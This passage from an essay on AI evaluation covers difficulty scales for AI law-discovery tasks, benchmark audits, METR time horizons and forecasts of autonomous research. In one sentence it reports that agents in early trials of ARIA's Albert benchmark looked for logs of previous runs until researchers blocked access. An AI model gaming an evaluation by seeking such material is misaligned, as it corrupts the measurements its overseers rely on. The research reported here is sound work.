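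This error limits how accurately the scale can predict success on a single task. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 and the properties account for 69% of their variance, the leftover error has a standard deviation of about 1.1. When the scale predicts a 50% chance of success, the true chance will then lie between about 25% and 75% for two-thirds of tasks. Predictions of the average success rate over many tasks can be much more accurate.

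Weighted sums of features work less well for questions that weren't built from a list of features. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites a reading test for teachers in which ratings of syntax, content and mental demands accounted for about 65% of the variance. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that features drawn from the text of medical examination questions predict little of their difficulty. These results favour generating laws to a specification over labelling existing ones.

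### Do the properties add up?

If difficulty is a weighted sum, replacing an easy law with a hard one should lower a solver's log-odds of success by the same amount whether the law stands alone or sits inside a complex system. The NewtonBench results of Zheng and colleagues allow a test of this. The table covers the six models that scored at least 40% overall. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the difference between the two drops, assuming that all 144 attempts in each cell of the grid (36 laws, four attempts each) were independent.

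| Model | Cost of a hard law, alone | Cost of a hard law, complex system | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 1.64 | +0.75 | −0.2 to 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.56 | 2.31 | −1.25 | −2.8 to 0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.58 | 2.99 | +0.41 | −0.7 to 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.83 | 2.88 | +0.05 | −1.0 to 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 2.43 | 3.41 | +0.98 | −0.3 to 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.04 | 2.87 | −0.17 | −1.3 to 1.0 |

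If the effects of a hard law and a complex system simply added together, each model's score on hard laws in complex systems could be predicted from its other three scores. For the two strongest models, this prediction is wrong in opposite directions. GPT-5 scored 30%, below the predicted 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14%, above the predicted 4%. If these differences are real, no adjustment to a shared scale could correct both, because a term that makes the combination harder would improve the prediction for GPT-5 but worsen it for Gemini.

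They may not be real. Gemini failed two of 144 attempts on easy laws alone, a score of 98.6%. That result is compatible with a true success rate from 95.1% to 99.8%, or log-odds from 3.0 to 6.4. With seven failures instead of two, Gemini's results would have been almost perfectly additive. At a success rate of 50%, the same number of attempts would fix the log-odds to within about 0.33. All six ranges in the table include zero, and the differences between the models could be due to chance.

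Averaging success rates across laws can also distort the comparison. Suppose a level contains two laws, and a solver's log-odds of success are 4 on one and 0 on the other. Its average success rate is 74%. Adding 2 to the difficulty of both laws lowers the average to 50%, but the log-odds computed from the average fall by only 1.05. The laws within a NewtonBench level vary in difficulty, so a proper test would fit the model to results for individual laws.

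The column for laws presented alone shows a clearer problem. From easy to hard laws, performance dropped by 0.89 for GPT-5 and by between 2.43 and 3.56 for the other five models. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the same change in the equation affects some solvers more than others, which the Rasch model does not allow. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second-strongest model and had the largest drop.

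A single scale can still rank these tasks. For all six models, hard laws in complex systems had the lowest success rate of the four combinations, and easy laws in isolation had the highest. Predicting the actual rates probably requires different weights for different solvers, at least for equation complexity.

### A study to calibrate the scale

No existing benchmark varies all these properties independently, so researchers would need to generate new laws. *Expression Sampler as a Dynamic Benchmark for Symbolic Regression* provides a program they could start from, which draws random formulas while controlling their complexity. The paper's tests suggest that most symbolic regression programs return formulas with too many nodes and too few input variables. A calibration study would also control the noise, trajectories, hidden variables and surrounding system.

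Seven properties with three levels each have 2,187 combinations, but 18 well-chosen ones are enough to estimate every separate effect if the effects are additive. Checking every pair of properties for interactions takes at least 99 combinations. Each combination also needs several laws, since laws with identical properties can still differ in difficulty. As a rough guide, 500 tasks, half of which have a given property, would determine that property's weight to within about 0.4, assuming one attempt at each task, success rates near 50% and a leftover error of 1.1.

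Before a solver attempts a task, the researchers should fit the true structure to data of the kind the solver will get, as Ji and colleagues did for Unsatz. If the fitted law fails the test, the task is unfair. They should also fit the most plausible rival structures to check that the data rule them out. If the solver chooses its own experiments, the researchers should run this check on a set of experiments that fits within the budget.

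The panel of reference solvers should include evolutionary programs, sparse selection, pre-trained networks and language-model agents. Otherwise the weights might only reflect what is hard for one family of solvers. The panel also needs both weak and strong solvers. An attempt provides information about difficulty in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success, so one attempt at a 50% success rate provides as much information as about 18 attempts at 98.6%. Weak solvers can therefore measure differences between easy tasks that strong solvers nearly always pass.

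The decisive test of the scale is predicting success rates on families of laws that were not used to fit its weights. Researchers could estimate the weights from mechanics, heat and chemistry, then predict success rates in optics and ecology. Holding out random tasks would be too lenient, because altered versions of the same law share features that the listed properties miss. The full scale should also predict better than one based only on formula size; otherwise the other properties are not worth measuring. Leaving out one family of solvers at a time would show whether the weights carry over to new kinds of solver.

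### Faulty tasks that pass for hard ones

A task that no solver passes gets the highest difficulty rating, even if the fault is in its answer key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that this is common. On four of the six physics benchmarks they audited, physicists examined the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt and found that the model was genuinely wrong on only 12.

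Across all six benchmarks, the auditors attributed 308 apparent failures as follows:

| Source of the failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Genuine error by the model | 19 | 6% |

The grading program gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) to a question about the tension in a rope because the same value appeared in the key as √6*P*/18. Another question, about the energy of a magnetic system, did not specify which of two conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

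CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, shows how much grading can affect a score. GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Physicists could audit 56 of these, and they derived their own reference answers. Graded against those answers, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems before the physicists repaired any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, so most of the gap between the reported score and 82.6% must come from grading. After the physicists repaired questions and excluded two, the model scored 87.5%.

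These corrections may be slightly too large. On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. They also removed faulty questions from those benchmarks, so the scores before and after cover different sets of questions. Neither problem could plausibly account for 238 of 250 apparent failures.

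Faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as solvers improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and impossible to pass. These tasks account for about 10% of all failures for a solver that fails half of the sound tasks, but 72% for one that fails only 2% of them. The hard end of a scale calibrated on the best solvers could therefore consist mostly of faulty tasks. The weights would be wrong too. For example, if graders wrongly reject long formulas more often than short ones, the scale will exaggerate the effect of length.

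Tests of law discovery are prone to two faults. The data may fit more than one law, and the grader may reject a correct law because it is written in a different form. Researchers can help detect the first fault by fitting both the true structure and its rivals to the data, and can check for the second by submitting the true law to the grader in several equivalent forms. They should also have an expert examine any task that strong solvers fail much more often than its properties predict.

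Some of the genuine failures had little to do with physics. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. No property of a law would predict such a mistake, which is one reason to expect some leftover error in any scale.

### Demand scales and human time

Researchers can also have people or a language model judge what a task demands, instead of measuring properties of the law and data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on levels from 0 to 5 or above, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. In the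 2026 journal version, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to human performance with the rule of thumb that about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question and about one in a thousand can answer a level 4 question.

For each of 15 language models, a separately trained program predicted the model's success from these ratings. The measure of accuracy was the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability averaged 0.84 on questions similar to the training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did equally well on familiar questions but fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and its score dropped more on new benchmarks than that of the programs using the ratings.

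Demand ratings have two advantages over a scale built for law discovery. They apply to any written task, so results can be compared across fields. Each model also has its own predictor, so the weights can differ between models, as the NewtonBench results suggest they should. However, a new model must attempt many rated questions before anyone can predict its performance.

However, the ratings are based on the text of a task, and much of the difficulty of law discovery is in the data. A satellite's law of motion is impossible to identify if its orbit is perfectly circular, but its track would look much the same in a prompt if the orbit were slightly uneven. A rubric for inductive reasoning would probably rate both tasks the same. Demand ratings could still add to a scale for law discovery by covering things that are hard to calculate, such as how much physics a task presupposes.

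Another possible measure is the time a skilled person needs, which is the usual measure for software tasks. It is easy to understand and has the same unit in every field. Zhou and colleagues include the logarithm of this time among their 18 demands but keep it separate from reasoning. They point out that ten simple additions require no deeper reasoning than one, though they take longer and leave more room for error. A solver that gets each addition right 99% of the time gets all ten right only 90% of the time, which lowers its log-odds of success from 4.6 to 2.2.

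For laws, human time is also hard to define. It depends on whether timing starts from a prepared table, as for Qin and Simon's volunteers, or from the observations, as for Kepler. There is no completion time for the volunteers who didn't find Kepler's law, or for a law that nobody has discovered yet. Human time is therefore better as a supplement to the scale than as a replacement. If skilled people attempted a sample of the calibration tasks, researchers could estimate how many hours of human work each difficulty level represents, and whether that number is the same when the difficulty comes from noisy data as when it comes from long formulas.

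## Using the scale to forecast autonomous research

A forecaster using a difficulty scale would estimate each new model's ability from the calibration tasks, extend the trend, and find the date when the trend reaches the difficulty of some class of discovery. This requires knowing how far apart the difficulties are, not just their order.

### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory releases one model each January, with abilities of 1 in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 5 in 2026. A forecaster wants to know when models will recover force laws from noisy positions when one of the bodies is invisible. The scale gives this class of problem a difficulty of 9: 4 for the size of the law, 1 for noise, 2 for two differentiations and 2 for the hidden body. Ability is rising by 2 a year, so the January 2028 model should reach 9 and succeed in half its attempts. Success in 88% of attempts requires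 an ability of 11, which the same trend reaches in 2029, and 98% requires 13, which it reaches in 2030.

If the correct weight for the hidden body is 4 instead of 2, the difficulty is 11 and the date moves to January 2029. The error in the date is the error in the difficulty divided by the yearly gain. Even with perfect weights, a leftover error of 1.1 per task, as in the number-series example, would shift the date for a single law by six or seven months in either direction.

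An error in the spacing between tasks that models have already attempted also changes the trend. In the table, the forecaster assumes that the latest yearly gain will continue, and the target stays four units above the 2026 model.

| True size of the step labelled 3 to 5 | Abilities in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Latest yearly gain | Difficulty of the target | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as labelled | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 9 | January 2028 |
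| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 8 | January 2030 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 7 | 4 | 11 | January 2027 |

All three rows put the models and the target in the same order, but their forecast dates differ by up to three years. Success rates can show the true spacing only where some solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The calibration study would provide such data up to the level of the best current solver. Beyond that level, the forecaster has to assume that the weights still apply.

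Gregory Lewis raises a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Claims about the pace of AI need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One well-known index of benchmark results rises roughly linearly while time horizons rise exponentially, and Lewis regards the two graphs as essentially the same with a transformed axis. Each unit on a log-odds scale for law discovery multiplies the odds of recovering a law by a fixed factor, but it does not represent a fixed amount of scientific progress.

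### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses difficulty in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe its method. METR assembled 228 software tasks with automatic scoring and paid engineers to attempt them, typically about four times each. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits

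ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are constants for that model. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, or 2^(α/β). If α is 2, β is 1 and *t* is in hours, the model succeeds at 88% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its horizon is four hours. This is close to the weighted-sum model of the last section, with the logarithm of human time as the only property.

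From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, or around June 2028 at the older seven-month pace.

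The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the latest pace. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains untested.

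Nguyen and Fithian found a spacing error like the one in the invented example. Using data on 26 models, they allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line either. Models would manage month-long tasks sooner than the straight line implies if difficulty rose little between 27 hours and a month, and later if it rose steeply.

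Human time includes the hours an engineer spends understanding the request, choosing an approach, and finding and fixing mistakes. A law's properties leave this work out because they describe only the law, its data and the apparatus. Human time also grows with the number of steps in a project, and research projects have many steps.

But how long a task takes people doesn't predict AI success in every field. Nguyen and Fithian cite low correlations for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of economically useful work. Law discovery could be another exception, since a program that tests a million formulas a second can try every six-operator tree from the earlier example in twenty minutes, while a person would need several lifetimes.

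Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. By contrast, researchers can generate harder laws and calculate their properties for almost nothing.

### A prediction about second-order laws

*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment with transcripts from December 2024, tested whether language models could independently investigate a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers, such as "each number must be larger than the one before". A model received three lists that obeyed the rule. It could then propose five more lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which obeyed it.

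Eleven models attempted ten rules and found 11% of them on average. Four models found none, five found one each, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Claude's lead is doubtful, because the researchers developed the instructions mostly with that model, and it found only three rules in each of two reruns.

About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model's output was in the wrong format. Most of the rest failed because the models tried to confirm their hypotheses instead of refuting them. When the rule was that the list's length must be prime, o1-preview spent its last round before answering on lists of one or two numbers and concluded that any list of at least two numbers satisfied the rule. A list of four numbers would have refuted this, and the model still had most of its rounds left.

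The team planned a larger study, to run until April 2025, in randomly generated worlds with invented objects and properties, so that models could not rely on recall. Other groups have since built similar tests, including DiscoverPhysics and Unsatz.

In early 2025, a commenter on *Numberwang* hoped that the larger study would place models between known theories, for example 30% of the way from special to general relativity. The commenter predicted that most models of the time could derive a law like Newton's from direct observations of forces and accelerations. The commenter also predicted that probably only OpenAI's o3 could work out a second-order law from distances and times alone, but that all frontier models would be able to within six months. One of the researchers doubted that a law's order would in itself make it harder to discover.

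The commenter was too optimistic about direct observation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recovered only 17% of the easy NewtonBench laws whose output it measured directly. These laws had been altered, though, and the commenter may have been thinking of laws closer to the textbook versions.

The six-month deadline fell in mid-2025. GPT-5, released that August, recovered 94% of NewtonBench's easy laws in simple systems and 69% in complex ones. The best model therefore probably met the prediction roughly on time, although only some of NewtonBench's systems involve motion and the agent also receives the other equations.

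The claim about *all* frontier models was wrong for unfamiliar laws. In DiscoverPhysics, over a year after the prediction, four of the 11 models passed no world in five attempts, even though agents could see velocities as well as positions. On the second-order wave laws in Unsatz, five of the nine models failed nearly two-thirds of their attempts.

None of these benchmarks gives a model only clean distances and times from a Newton-like world, so the prediction as worded has not been fully scored. It also did not specify a noise level, number of readings or success rate. On a difficulty scale, the prediction might have been that a model would succeed in half of all attempts to find a power law one alteration away from the textbook version, using 100 readings with 1% noise that had to be differentiated twice. Anyone could then have tested it at the deadline.

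### How quickly a scale runs out

Models can also reach the top of a scale sooner than forecasters expect. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

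Todd's two forecasts imply a gain of 4.2 in log-odds over three to four years, but the models gained 3.2 in about nine months. Todd attributes the error partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd also blames reading percentages as if they were evenly spaced, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds correct for this by making the two steps nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.81.

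FrontierMath can barely measure progress beyond 94%. It has 300 problems, according to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, so a model that scores 94% has 18 left. Solving nine more would add 0.72 to the model's log-odds, compared with 0.12 if it had started at 50%. The benchmark of rearranged Feynman laws has similarly little room left, since SRHarness has solved all but 7 of its 111 laws.

Software forecasts have had the same problem. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test the model, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress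 at the pace METR reported in November. METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

With a scale based on the properties of laws, researchers could keep adding harder tasks before the existing ones run out. They would still have to recalibrate the weights as solvers improved.

### Posed problems and found problems

Forecasting research this way also means assuming that recovering laws resembles doing research. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, deny this. In their terms, the "easy problem" of science is finding the best answer once someone has specified the inputs, the output and a measure of success, and the "hard problem" is coming up with that specification. A scientist has to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it must satisfy, and often revises both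 along the way.

One example is STAHLp, a 1986 program by Donald Rose and Pat Langley that reproduced the discovery of oxygen's role in reactions with metals. The program started with the old theory that mercury consists of its calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a supposed fire substance. It was also given Joseph Priestley's observation that the calx turns into mercury and a colourless gas. STAHLp combined the two, found a contradiction, and repaired it by adding the gas to the mercury side of the old theory's reaction.

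Antoine Lavoisier had to do much more. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air took part in chemical reactions, so they had no reason to include a gas in the equation. Lavoisier extended chemistry to cover air and began weighing it. The programmers had also picked two helpful facts from a large and contradictory record.

AI Feynman had similar help with gravitation. Its data table contained two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant, whereas Newton had to suppose that such a constant existed and that no other quantity affected the force.

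Researchers in Simon and Langley's tradition reply that finding a problem is itself a kind of problem solving. Simon expected search guided by rules of thumb to work for scientific tasks beyond fitting laws to data. In 1988, Deepak Kulkarni and Simon published KEKADA, a program that compared each experimental result with its prediction and made any mismatch its next problem. It reproduced much of the route Hans Krebs took to discover how the liver makes urea.

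KEKADA shows that a program can generate some of its own problems, but its programmers supplied the expectations that a result could violate. The dispute is therefore about whether a machine can acquire a sense of which questions matter without people building it in for each case. Battleday and Gershman think students learn this largely from their advisers. They don't rule out that language models could learn it too, but in 2024 they saw humans as the only system that could solve the hard problem.

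Progress in mathematics since then does little to settle this dispute, because mathematicians had already stated the problems AI solved precisely and judged them important. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new insights. Yet OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had not expected AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

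METR has tested the other ability more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One kind of design task is limited evidence. It suggests that Battleday and Gershman's distinction still describes a real weakness in late 2026, but it doesn't show that the weakness will last.

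A difficulty scale can include part of the hard problem, since a task with many irrelevant columns, unmeasured variables and no descriptions makes the solver decide what belongs in the theory. But someone still chose the system and declared that it had a law worth finding.

### From recovered laws to research output

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), comes a little closer to a research project. It puts language models in five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has around five rules that differ from those on Earth, and three to six instruments. The system, called Albert, divides the work between several roles played by the same model. One proposes hypotheses, one picks which to test, and one carries out the experiment. Albert can work for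 up to 24 hours and decides when to submit a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Which model does better depends on the world, so a single ability score would again leave out part of the difference between them.

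Rowstron and Chadha plot the scores by release date and see a significant increase over about six months. A forecaster should be cautious about extending that trend. The score counts only the best of three runs in each world, so a model that finds every rule in half of its runs would get a perfect score seven times out of eight. The score also does not penalize wrong rules, and it counts every rule equally, however hard it is. In early trials, some agents also looked for the logs of previous runs, and the researchers then blocked access to them.

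Albert tests persistence and the choice of experiments over a long investigation, but Rowstron and Chadha say that it does not test real-world discovery from end to end. A real project also includes choosing the question, building the apparatus, abandoning dead ends and persuading others that the result is right. If finding the formula takes a tenth of a project's time, automating that step completely makes the project only 11% faster.

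METR's study of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 provides evidence about actual research output. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The study doesn't measure autonomous research, because people still worked alongside the models. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

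None of these studies reports a correlation between law recovery and research output. The nearest substitute is a comparison between the two versions of SciLaws-Bench by Huang and colleagues. Across the eight models listed earlier, scores for recovering altered laws in simulations correlate at about 0.83 with scores for improving on published formulas using real data. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. GPT-6 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 14 points on the simulated laws but by only 2 on the real data. Even the real-data problems came with a dataset and a formula to beat, so the models did not have to find the problems themselves.

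Law recovery may also improve faster than the rest of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. A simulator can check a proposed law in the same way, and developers can generate as many laws as they need for training. If law recovery does improve faster, a forecaster who treats it as a stand-in for research will expect autonomous research too early.

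To measure the connection, researchers could give the same models calibrated laws to discover and complete projects to carry out, and have experts judge the projects without knowing which model did them. They should compare models released at about the same time, because almost any two abilities improve together over the years. In MechBench, 43% of GPT-6-Astra's correct laws came with a wrong mechanism, so the study should probably score explanations separately from formulas.
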